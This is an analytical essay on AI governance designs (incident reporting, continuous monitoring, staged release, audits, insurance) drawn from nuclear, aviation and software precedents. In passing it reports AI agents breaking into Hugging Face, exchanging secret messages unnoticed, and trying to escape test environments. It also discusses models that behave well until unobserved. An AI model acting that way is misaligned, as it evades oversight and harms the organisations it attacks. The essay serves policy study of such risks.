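In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The other was undamaged, but regulators kept it shut until October 1985. Other utilities could see that an accident at one company's plant might close their own, and before the end of 1979 the industry had set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

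INPO sends teams to evaluate every US nuclear plant, and the teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The chief executive of the company that runs the plant receives its grade. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade means higher premiums.

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a percentage of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. It is close to an effective speed, because every shutdown lowers it, whether for a failure, a repair or an inspection. The median US reactor's capacity factor rose from about 64% in 1985–1987 to almost 90% in 2000–2002, according to surveys in the trade magazine Nuclear News (2015). That is 40% more electricity from the same capacity. The median has stayed near 90% since. The surviving reactor at Three Mile Island reached almost 99% in 2016–2018,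 according to Nuclear News' *U.S. Nuclear Capacity Factors* (2019).

*U.S. nuclear capacity factors* (Gallier, 2020) credits INPO with spurring the improvement. PNNL, a US government laboratory, more cautiously attributes the rise to modified plants, better operation and maintenance, and more attention to training, and calls the success of the industry's improvement programme "partly due" to INPO. INPO covered every plant, so researchers have no uninspected plants to compare with the inspected ones.

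The timing also weakens the case that INPO caused the rise. INPO had existed for about six years when the median was still 64%, and four-fifths of the later rise came after 1988–1990. Its methods may have needed a decade to change how people ran their plants. But in the 1990s several states also opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave some owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. INPO probably contributed to the rise, but nobody can say how much.

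An unplanned shutdown is a safety warning and also loses sales, so the same maintenance can reduce both problems. A few long outages also matter a great deal. The average capacity factor fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2007–2009 and 2010–2012, when three plants had prolonged outages. Across 104 reactors, that equals the full-capacity output of about two and a half reactors. According to Nuclear News, a long outage at one plant generally doesn't affect the others, so Three Mile Island was unusual because it did.

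Reactor construction went badly in the same years. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no full-power operating licence for more than a year and applied new requirements to half-built plants. Builders had to redesign systems and redo finished work while paying very high interest on their loans. The first reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee took from 1973 to 1996 to complete. Safety rules were only one of several causes of these problems, since costs had been rising steeply before 1979 and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

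The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a clearer case of a rule costing far more than necessary. Regulators began to require detailed evacuation plans after the Three Mile Island accident, when Shoreham's construction was already well advanced. The county and the state decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in the planning. The owner finished the plant at a cost of about $6 billion but never ran it commercially. Rejecting the site before construction would have given residents the same protection for a small fraction of the money.

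The inspectorate worked with operators on existing machines, whereas the construction rules changed while builders were spending money. This difference supports Abiri's point about predictability.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

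The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about the hazards reported. The FAA generally waives penalties for someone who reports promptly if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

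US airlines now carry several times as many passengers as they did in the 1970s, and fatal crashes have become far rarer. Nobody can isolate how much voluntary safety reports contributed, because airlines also introduced ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance systems and better simulators over the same decades. Since people choose whether to report, a rise in reports may reflect more danger or just more willingness to report it.

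The programme is still a promising kind of rule because filling in a form takes a pilot only a few minutes, so it has to prevent only a very small loss of flying time to make up for that. A serious failure can ground an aircraft for a long time. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model, and US regulators grounded it for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people.

### Software teams and error budgets

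Software teams release changes often and can usually undo a bad one within hours, so they learn quickly what works. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys them about how often they release, how many of their changes cause failures, and how fast they recover. Its best-known finding is that teams that release more often also tend to have lower failure rates.

Faster groups did not always report fewer failures. In the 2024 survey, the fastest group said that about 5% of its changes failed and the slowest said 40%, but the second-fastest group reported 20%, twice as much as the group below it. The link also doesn't prove that frequent releases prevent failures. Frequent releases could be safer because small changes are easier to test and reverse than large ones, but skilled teams may both release more often and have fewer failures.

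AI coding tools have weakened the connection between speed and stability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI raises the amount of work teams deliver but often reduces stability. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey behind this result, according to DORA's *2025年AI辅助软件开发状况报告* (2025) ("State of AI-assisted Software Development"). Harvey, who leads DORA, was not surprised. He told TechTarget that companies always feel pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

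Data from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, show a similar pattern. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises the company's data on more than 28 million automated runs. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. Code written by AI broke more often and took longer to fix. So most teams had raised their working speed by much more than their effective speed.

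An error budget is a rule for deciding when such a team should slow down. The team sets a reliability target, for instance that its service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure over 30 days. While some of those minutes remain, the team can release as often as it likes. Once the minutes run out, it stops adding features and works only on reliability until the service is back within its target.

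Google's engineers popularized the error budget, which limits how much a service can fail before its developers must pause new releases. This gives developers a reason to care about failures without delaying teams whose services work well. The evidence that it makes teams faster comes mostly from companies' own accounts. The method also requires failures that a team can count and reverse, so it would not suit a failure such as an AI model escaping with a copy of its own weights.

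### Whether good rules generally pay for themselves

Economists have studied a more general version of this question for three decades. The Porter hypothesis, which Abiri uses in his argument, originally concerned environmental rules. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that strict but well-designed rules lead to more innovation. The strong form adds that this innovation raises profits or productivity despite the cost of complying.

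The weak form of the Porter hypothesis has fairly good support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. The size of the effect depended on the type of country and on whether a study looked at firms, industries or whole economies. But green innovation is partly what the rules demand, so a company that invents a better filter because the law requires one may still be worse off than before.

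The strong form has much less support. An older review, *Productivity and environmental regulation*, concludes that most of the evidence shows a rather negative effect on the regulated firms, though it describes much of the research as weak. The OECD calls the results on productivity ambiguous. Published estimates most often show no statistically significant effect.

Positive results are more likely for regions and countries than for single firms. One reason may be that regulation drives the least productive firms out of business and moves their production to more productive ones, a possibility that the OECD also raises. Average productivity then rises even if no firm improves. If so, the regional and national results would not show whether a rule will make a particular frontier developer faster.

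Environmental rules are an imperfect comparison because they mostly prevent harm to people outside the regulated company. A rule that prevents a developer's own stoppages can offset its burden more directly. Still, these studies give no reason to assume that a safety rule will do so just because it is well designed.

### What the successes had in common

In the more successful cases, failures were frequent enough to learn from. American boilers exploded about three times a week in 1880, so inspectors soon found out which defects were dangerous. Reactors very rarely melt down, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can track unplanned shutdowns and other small events that may share causes with a major accident.

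Frontier AI has many small failures, such as the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but they are not always visible, as the secret messages between OpenAI's agents showed. It is also unclear whether small failures give warning of the worst ones. A model that deliberately behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm would leave few near misses to study.

Operators in these industries could also find out quickly whether a precaution had worked. A pressure test, for example, shows whether a boiler can hold one and a half times its working pressure. Developers can similarly test containment by having AI agents try to break out, as OpenAI did in September. But they have no comparable test of whether a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching, because the model may recognise the test. Fast feedback is therefore realistic for security and containment,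 but much less so for a model's intentions.

It also matters who loses when something fails. A utility loses sales whenever its reactor stops, but in Victorian Britain injured workers rarely won damages, and one boiler-maker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Better liability law seems to have helped in the United States. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that industrial injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law clarified who was liable and made insurance for injured workers compulsory. Better machinery and working practices also contributed.

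Frontier developers bear only part of the losses from their failures, because the organisations their agents break into also lose time. California's lawsuit may show how much of that loss a court will make the developer cover. Insurance would not fully solve this problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out that competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research, because their rivals can use the results.

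Inspectors need to understand the work they inspect. INPO borrows people who run reactors, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1838 didn't have a list of things to check. Inspection without such knowledge can be worse than useless. *Auditing of AI* (2024) warns that box-ticking wastes resources and creates a false sense of security. METR and the other evaluators now working inside frontier developers have the expertise but often lack time and access, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found during their six days on site.

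Two further conditions helped INPO and the steamboat inspectors, and frontier AI largely lacks both. In 1979, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could welcome a neighbouring utility's experts into a reactor control room without losing customers to it. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would see a rival's most valuable secrets. Using independent evaluators avoids some of this problem, but developers still worry that their secrets could leak.

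The technology was also fairly stable. The western steamboat engine had reached its standard form by the end of the 1830s, so the inspectors of 1852 were checking a familiar machine. Frontier models change every few months, and a test that suits one may miss the dangers of the next. The systems around a model, such as network isolation, access permissions and activity logs, probably change more slowly, so inspectors could learn to check them well even as the models change. Several of the failures of 2026 also began in these systems.

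## Forms of governance that could speed developers up

In the formula for effective speed, a developer's overhead, the number of failures it has and the time it loses to each one all slow it down. A rule can speed the developer up by reducing any of these. A rule can also change who bears the loss from a failure, which saves no time by itself but gives the developer more reason to prevent failures that mainly harm others. The table sorts nine designs by what they change.

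| Design | What it mainly changes | Who gains speed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Number of failures | Every developer that receives useful warnings | Companies hide failures or file vague reports |
| Safety management systems | Number of failures and time lost to each | The developer that runs one | Monitoring turns into paperwork |
| Stopping only the affected work | Time lost per failure | The developer that had the failure | The fault has spread further than anyone knows |
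| Staged release | Time lost per failure, and the wait for revenue | Developers of closed models | Vetted users misuse or leak their access |
| One evaluation for several regulators | Overhead | Developers that sell in several jurisdictions | Every regulator misses the same fault |
| Review with a fixed deadline | Overhead, mainly waiting time | Developers with a model ready to release | The reviewer runs out of time |
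| Industry standards body | Overhead | Frontier developers, especially established ones | The companies that fund it shape the tests |
| Independent auditors | Number of failures, at the price of some overhead | Developers whose own checks miss faults | Auditors lack standards, access or independence |
| Insurance or a mutual | Who bears the loss | Mostly the outsiders who would have lost time | Premiums don't depend on precautions |

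### Warning other developers

Developers sometimes make the same mistakes. IFP notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar but less elaborate incidents. If the first organisation to find such a fault quickly warned the others, they could avoid having to stop work. A useful warning would explain what the model was doing, which control failed, how staff noticed and what fixed the problem. It could also cover near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed.

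Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers each have one failure for every four months of work and lose two months to each failure. A fifth of each developer's failures repeat faults that its rivals have already found, and each rival found half of those. If nobody shares failure reports, each developer works at 67% of the speed it would have without failures. If all three share, and this takes 1% of their capacity, each works at 71% of that speed, about 6% faster. If only one shares, it becomes 1% slower and its rivals become about 3% faster.

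Each developer would therefore do best by reading the others' reports without writing any. The group could prevent this by sending reports only to companies that file their own. Someone would still have to judge the quality of the reports, because a company could keep its access by filing vague ones.

It is also hard to define what companies must report. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examines a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that includes incident reporting. She points out that a 2022 US law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A workable rule would need a clear threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and terms of confidentiality. It would still miss most incidents involving open-weight models, because the developer can't observe how people use a model they have downloaded.

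Companies may not report failures if the reports can be used against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make other developers more cautious about what they write down. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the operations specialist Timothy Laseter argues that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses because they feared punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where companies need both a reason to disclose defects and a credible penalty if they don't act. An AI rule could provide both by reducing the penalty for failures that a company reports promptly and raising it for those it conceals.

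Secrecy is a smaller obstacle here than in most forms of oversight, because disclosing a fault in a network filter reveals little about how a company trains its models. Anonymity is harder to preserve, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and an unnamed report might soon be traced to one of them. An independent body could keep the full report and circulate only a description of the fault and the fix.

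Congress may make some reporting compulsory. According to Buie-Moltz, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require reporting, risk management, independent audits and continuing assessments.

### Continuous checks instead of a single test

Many proposed rules would require a single test of a model, shortly before its release. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that no test can cover every task, tool and setting a general-purpose system will meet. Some of the tools won't exist yet at the time of the test. He would keep such tests as a minimum and add a safety management system that continuously assesses what the AI does in use. Obligations would grow with a system's autonomy and reach. Developers that monitor honestly, disclose incidents and repair faults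 quickly would receive some legal protection.

Stoica is mainly concerned with products in use, but the stoppages of 2026 began inside the companies. A developer would therefore gain more speed by applying the same idea to training and internal tests. Suppose it checks its systems every three months and a fault appears at a random time between checks. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for six weeks. If the developer has to redo all the work since the fault appeared and spend two weeks on repairs, it loses about two months. If continuous monitoring finds the fault almost at once, it loses only the two weeks spent on repairs.

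At one fault for every four months of work, this would raise effective speed from 0.67 to 0.89, not counting overhead. Monitoring could then take up to 25% of the developer's capacity before it slowed the developer down. These figures are close to the best case, because many faults don't spoil all the work that follows them.

Continuous checks can replace a test before release only if the developer can still act on the problems they reveal. A developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights, so the case for a demanding test before release is strongest for open-weight models. Khan makes a related point about liability, which can't undo a catastrophe.

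A safety management system can also become a set of documents showing only that procedures exist. An outside party could guard against this by planting known faults and recording how many the company's staff catch, and how quickly. Stoica may have a commercial interest in continuous evaluation, since he chairs several AI companies, including Arena, which publishes rankings of models, but his argument about the limits of a single test is still sound.

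### Stopping only the affected work

After a failure, a developer may halt far more work than the fault affects because it doesn't yet know how far the problem extends. It can reduce this loss by running projects on separate networks with separate credentials, and by writing down in advance which events stop which projects, who can order a restart, and what evidence that person needs.

OpenAI's two general pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all research, limiting them to two-fifths of the research would have saved the equivalent of 15 days, or about 4% of the year. The actual saving would have been smaller because some work continued during the pauses.

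This approach fails if the projects have more in common than the developer thinks. Several teams may use the same model or infrastructure, and OpenAI's agents exchanged secret messages for months before anyone noticed. It would therefore be safer to stop a wide set of projects first and let each one restart as investigators clear it. Good activity logs would help investigators clear projects faster.

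Regulators would need to agree to the procedure beforehand, or they might order a general halt anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. According to Buie-Moltz, it would also require developers of certain powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The less drastic options would be useful for a partial stop.

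### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer first sells a model to customers it has vetted and extends access as it finishes its safeguards. Anthropic does something similar with Mythos 5.2. If the model misbehaves, fewer people are affected and the developer can contact all of them. The developer also earns money and learns about faults sooner than if it had waited until every safeguard was ready.

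Vetting customers may be worthwhile even if it covers only a small group. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports that, according to Ramp's AI Index, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers. Vetting a few hundred large customers could therefore open up much of the market, although the biggest customers won't always be the safest.

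Under staged release, start-ups may wait months for a model that their larger, vetted competitors already use. A vetted customer's employee could still misuse the model or share the login. Staged release also doesn't address failures inside the developer, and it doesn't work for open weights because a single customer can give copies to everyone.

### One evaluation for several regulators

Frontier developers increasingly answer to several authorities. Khan notes that the EU's code of practice, American state laws and the US government's voluntary tests don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so a developer may have to present much the same evidence in several forms.

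If regulators all accepted the same evaluation, developers would probably save only a little staff time and compute. Scott Alexander guessed that testing and disclosure rules add about 1% to a developer's costs, so by that estimate ending duplication would save at most 1%. Shorter waits could matter more. If two authorities each take 30 days and the second waits for the first to finish, letting them share evidence and work in parallel would save 30 days.

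If regulators share an evaluation and its designers forget to test for a certain danger, no second regulator is likely to catch the omission. Khan adds that a single set of standards is easier for the industry to influence than several. One remedy would be to share the routine tests but let each regulator add a few of its own, although this would lose some of the time saved by sharing.

The order in which Congress changes the rules also matters. OpenAI's framework would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal system. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws first, there could be a period with neither the old rules nor the new tests. Developers would be faster during that period only because nobody would be checking them.

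### When the reviewer misses the deadline

OpenAI's framework would also require an evaluation before the most capable models reach the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests frontier models, would conduct it. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and would have to finish within a period set by law. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

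A review deadline lets a company plan. Without one, a review can drag on, as it did for Baidu's Ernie Bot, or the government can intervene suddenly. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* mentions that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns.

But automatic permission weakens the review when the reviewer is busiest. Anthropic and OpenAI released their flagship models eight days apart in November 2026. Suppose a reviewer receives two models eight days apart and can review only one at a time. Each review takes 30 days of work, and each deadline is 30 days after the model arrives. The reviewer would finish the first model on day 30 and have only eight days for the second before its deadline on day 38. Under OpenAI's rule, the second developer could then release its model anyway.

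Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. In this example, 22 more days would be enough to complete the review, but that is almost half of the seven weeks that a model typically holds the lead. As a compromise, the developer could sell the model to vetted customers during the extension. It would lose only part of its sales, and the reviewer would still have time to find a serious fault before wide release.

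The law would also have to specify when the review period starts. If it starts when a company sends its first file, the company can use up the reviewer's time by supplying access and documents slowly. It would be better for the period to start once the reviewer has everything on a published list. The law would also need to set a threshold below which an update requires no new review.

More funding would shorten the queue. Khan reports that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and IFP recommends at least $84 million. Khan thinks the scarcest resource would be experts rather than compute, and AI companies can pay experts more. Anthropic has proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Under that system, a shortage of reviewers would delay developers instead of letting models through unchecked.

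### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed that the industry pay for most of the reviewing. He would model the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

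The body would set a threshold on a series of tests, and any model above it would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, though enforcing a limit on the pace of development is a separate problem.

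Industry funding could speed up the reviews, because the body could pay enough to hire good engineers. It would also give the companies influence over their examiner, especially since Hassabis would have them help write the first tests. He wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, so developers can't train their models to pass them. That would reduce the problem, but only if the companies couldn't cut the funding when they disliked the results.

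Established companies might also use the body to keep others out. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* points out that Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, which answers the usual complaint that such rules burden small companies. But the exemption ends when a small company builds a model good enough to compete with the leaders. Khan compares the similar requirements in OpenAI's framework to a tollbooth at that point. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce what a newcomer has to pay.

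Foreign developers are another difficulty. ITPro notes that Hassabis gives them only one reason to submit to an American body, which is access to the American market. This may be enough for a company that sells there, but it is unlikely to matter much to one that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter at first. Frequent updates make the tests harder to game, but they also make it harder for developers to plan. The body could limit the disruption by judging each model against the tests in force when its developer submitted it.

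### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to begin building a profession of independent AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law, however, requires developers to have an audit.

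SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider their expertise, methods and independence before approving them. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. To avoid duplicated work, the state should, where practicable, accept audits a company has already had for similar purposes. This applies only to California's own requirements, so it doesn't make any other regulator accept a Californian audit.

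AB 1405 sets basic rules for anyone who audits whether a company's controls meet state law. From 2029, all such auditors must register. The law bars them from auditing their own work and from assigning anyone to an audit who helped run the audited activity at the company within the past year (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

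The auditor's report must list each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state what the auditor couldn't examine. The last requirement helps guard against audits that are mere paperwork, because if a company restricts the auditor's access, the auditor must disclose that in the report. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

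An audit does not guarantee legal protection. An earlier version of SB 813 might have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the provision's meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer that did not fix a deficiency it listed. This makes ignoring the report risky, but it may also discourage some companies from commissioning an audit.

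The laws will therefore make a developer faster only if auditors find faults that its own staff would have missed. Auditors may not be able to do this for some time. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as "premature", arguing that the field lacked objective standards and that a registry without them would breed distrust. The enacted law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, so it doesn't fully address this objection.

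Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many companies to inspect directly, but there are few enough frontier developers for governments to inspect them directly. Government inspectors might be quicker to organise, and they wouldn't depend on the companies for fees.

Mondaq reports that Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought several deadlines forward to 2027 and asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and on reporting incidents in which developers lose control of a model. On-site auditors would be more likely than auditors who visited once a year to catch a fault before it stopped anyone's work.

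### Insurance and a developers' mutual

People outside a developer may lose more from its failures than the developer does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. These are opinions rather than measured losses, but they fit the earlier point that a developer may do too little prevention when others lose time to its failures. If it also had to pay for their lost time, it would have reason to accept more overhead.

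Liability law would have to make developers pay for the harm they cause before anyone could insure them against that cost. Khan points out that OpenAI's framework supports liability for severe harms but leaves the main questions open, such as who can sue and what standard of care the developer must meet. Once the law settled those questions, an insurer could charge less to developers with better safeguards. Precautions would then save a developer money even in years without an accident. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would instead weaken the incentive to take precautions, because careless companies would no longer bear the full cost of their failures.

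Ordinary insurers would have few customers and little history to base prices on. Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Unlike competing insurers, a mutual that covered all developers would have good reason to pay for safety research, since the research would reduce its own claims. It could also inspect every member and pass on warnings without revealing more than necessary.

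Sharing losses weakens each member's incentive to prevent them, though. If five members split a $500 million claim equally, a developer that could have prevented the failure pays only $100 million. The mutual would therefore need to charge that developer a larger share of the claim and higher premiums afterward. The mutual's founders might also charge newcomers unfairly or refuse to insure them. If the law made insurance compulsory, it should require the mutual to admit any developer on published terms.

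This kind of insurance fund couldn't cover the worst outcomes, because a premium can't reflect a loss that would bankrupt every member, and nobody could use a payout after an irreversible catastrophe. Insurance is better suited to losses like the break-ins and lost weeks of 2026.

### Whether customers adopt trusted products faster

Stoica argues that clear rules "can increase trust and adoption" and so give companies a competitive advantage, but he offers no figures. The idea is plausible. For example, a bank might buy a system sooner if an independent auditor had already examined it, because the bank could skip some of its own checks.

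The business customers in PYMNTS' report seem less concerned. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says that most of them don't use the newest models anyway and wouldn't stop adopting AI if the frontier slowed down. This is one executive's opinion, but it suggests that a short delay for a safety check may lose a developer fewer customers than the developer fears, and that distrust of the newest models isn't what holds most customers back.

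Both arguments concern how fast customers adopt AI, which is different from how fast a developer improves it. More sales bring in money for chips, but serving more customers takes compute that could have gone to research. Trust could therefore be a good commercial reason to accept oversight without making the developer's research faster.

A company that earns customers' trust may not get the benefit of it. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, an accident at either will make them wary of both. Audits that customers can read and compare would help the careful company keep more of the benefit, which is a reason to publish at least a summary of each.

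### What a developer would adopt alone

Only some of the designs could speed up a developer whose rivals did not adopt them. Continuous monitoring and procedures that stop only the affected work can do so, because the company that pays for them also avoids the lost time. Staged release can too, at least for closed models. A developer might also hire an auditor if it doubted its own checks. None of these measures needs a law unless the developer considers only its next release or much of the loss would fall on others.

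Incident sharing fails the test because a company that shares alone mostly helps its rivals. But an agreement among developers may be enough to make sharing work, since the group can exclude anyone who doesn't contribute. A law would still help by protecting companies that report honestly and punishing those that conceal incidents.

A 30-day review also fails if only one company accepts it, because the wait could use up about three-fifths of a typical seven-week lead. If every frontier developer waits equally long, none falls behind the others. Hassabis's standards body is therefore more likely to work once its tests are compulsory, though developers outside its reach could still gain on those it covers.

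Other designs are outside a developer's control. Only regulators can agree to accept one another's evaluations or bind themselves to a deadline, and only courts and legislatures can make developers compensate outsiders for lost time. Without that liability, a company that bought generous insurance would have an expense its rivals did not.

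## Whether safer development leads to a faster race

A rule that makes fast development less dangerous also gives developers less reason to go slowly. If they speed up in response, they undo part of the safety gain, an effect called offsetting. The formula for effective speed leaves out offsetting because it assumes that a developer keeps working as before when a rule prevents some of its failures.

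### Seat belts and racing drivers

The best-known study of offsetting is about cars. In the 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he suggested that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less costly to them. Peltzman believed that extra deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the gain for those inside, according to one of his critics, Robertson, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977).

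Later studies found much less offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but far less than the protection the devices provided. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), Peltzman called his own study "primitive" and said his critics dispute how much offsetting occurs in particular cases, not whether it occurs.

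The response may be larger among people who compete directly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Frontier developers are more like racing drivers than commuters, since each loses something when a rival gets ahead. But this is one study of a small and unusual group, so it offers little guidance on how much of a safety gain a company would offset.

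### How much developers might give back

In Gan's model, a developer slows down only if an extra month removes enough hazard. When safety research becomes more productive, each month removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but less danger remains to be removed. In Gan's estimates for AI, the second effect is stronger for racing developers when productivity is above the baseline. Waiting is then worth less to them, so they speed up.

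The table shows what happens when Gan makes safety research more productive and leaves the rewards for winning unchanged. The last column compares the two probabilities.

| Productivity of safety research | Research share when racing | Probability of catastrophe if the share stayed at 50% | Probability after developers speed up | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | None |
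| 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The probability of catastrophe still falls in every row. In the last row, developers reach the model's maximum share of 95%, because the other 5% of compute goes to safety. They might have offset more of the reduction in risk if they could have moved more compute.

Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75% and have no compute left for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if the research share had stayed at 50%, so the added research again cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

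These figures could be too high or too low. The model ignores revenue from customers during the takeoff period, so developers lose nothing by abandoning their customers. A real company needs that revenue and would probably speed up less. But a real company might also respond to better safety methods by doing less safety work, which developers in the model can't do.

Offsetting isn't necessarily a mistake. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the best common rule also lets developers go faster, raising the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Weaker safety research wouldn't slow the race. When Gan makes it 25% less productive, waiting achieves so little that developers race at the maximum share, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89%.

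### When a safety advance could backfire

In some other models, developers can take enough extra risk to cancel or even outweigh the safety gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a new technology successfully, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or wait until it knows more. A state with more knowledge can also use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

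In one example, the states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can hold back. They wait while one is ahead, and use only the weaker version if the other catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version at every stage. A safety advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make each use safer but a disaster more likely overall.

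According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competitors that are not yet using the riskiest technologies may respond to a safety advance by switching to riskier ones, which reduces or reverses its benefit. Competitors that already use the riskiest technologies, as very hostile rivals are more likely to do, have nothing riskier to switch to, so the advance lowers the risk. A large enough advance also lowers the risk for mildly hostile rivals. The jump in the example is sudden partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. A developer that can adjust its speed gradually, as in Gan's model, would probably respond less abruptly.

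Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned a related model of competing companies into a web app, reaches a similar conclusion. Better safety methods reduce the risk if companies are near the point where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, but if they are well below it, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a small improvement in safety methods. The group considers an overall increase in risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because that would require restrictive assumptions about how the safety method works and how the winner is determined.

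Frontier developers hold some systems back. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 mainly to vetted customers, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If slightly better safeguards persuaded a company to release a model like these widely, the public could be in more danger. Extra risk-taking therefore seems more likely to cancel a safety gain in release decisions than in training, where competition already pushes developers to go fast.

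### When saved compute goes into the race

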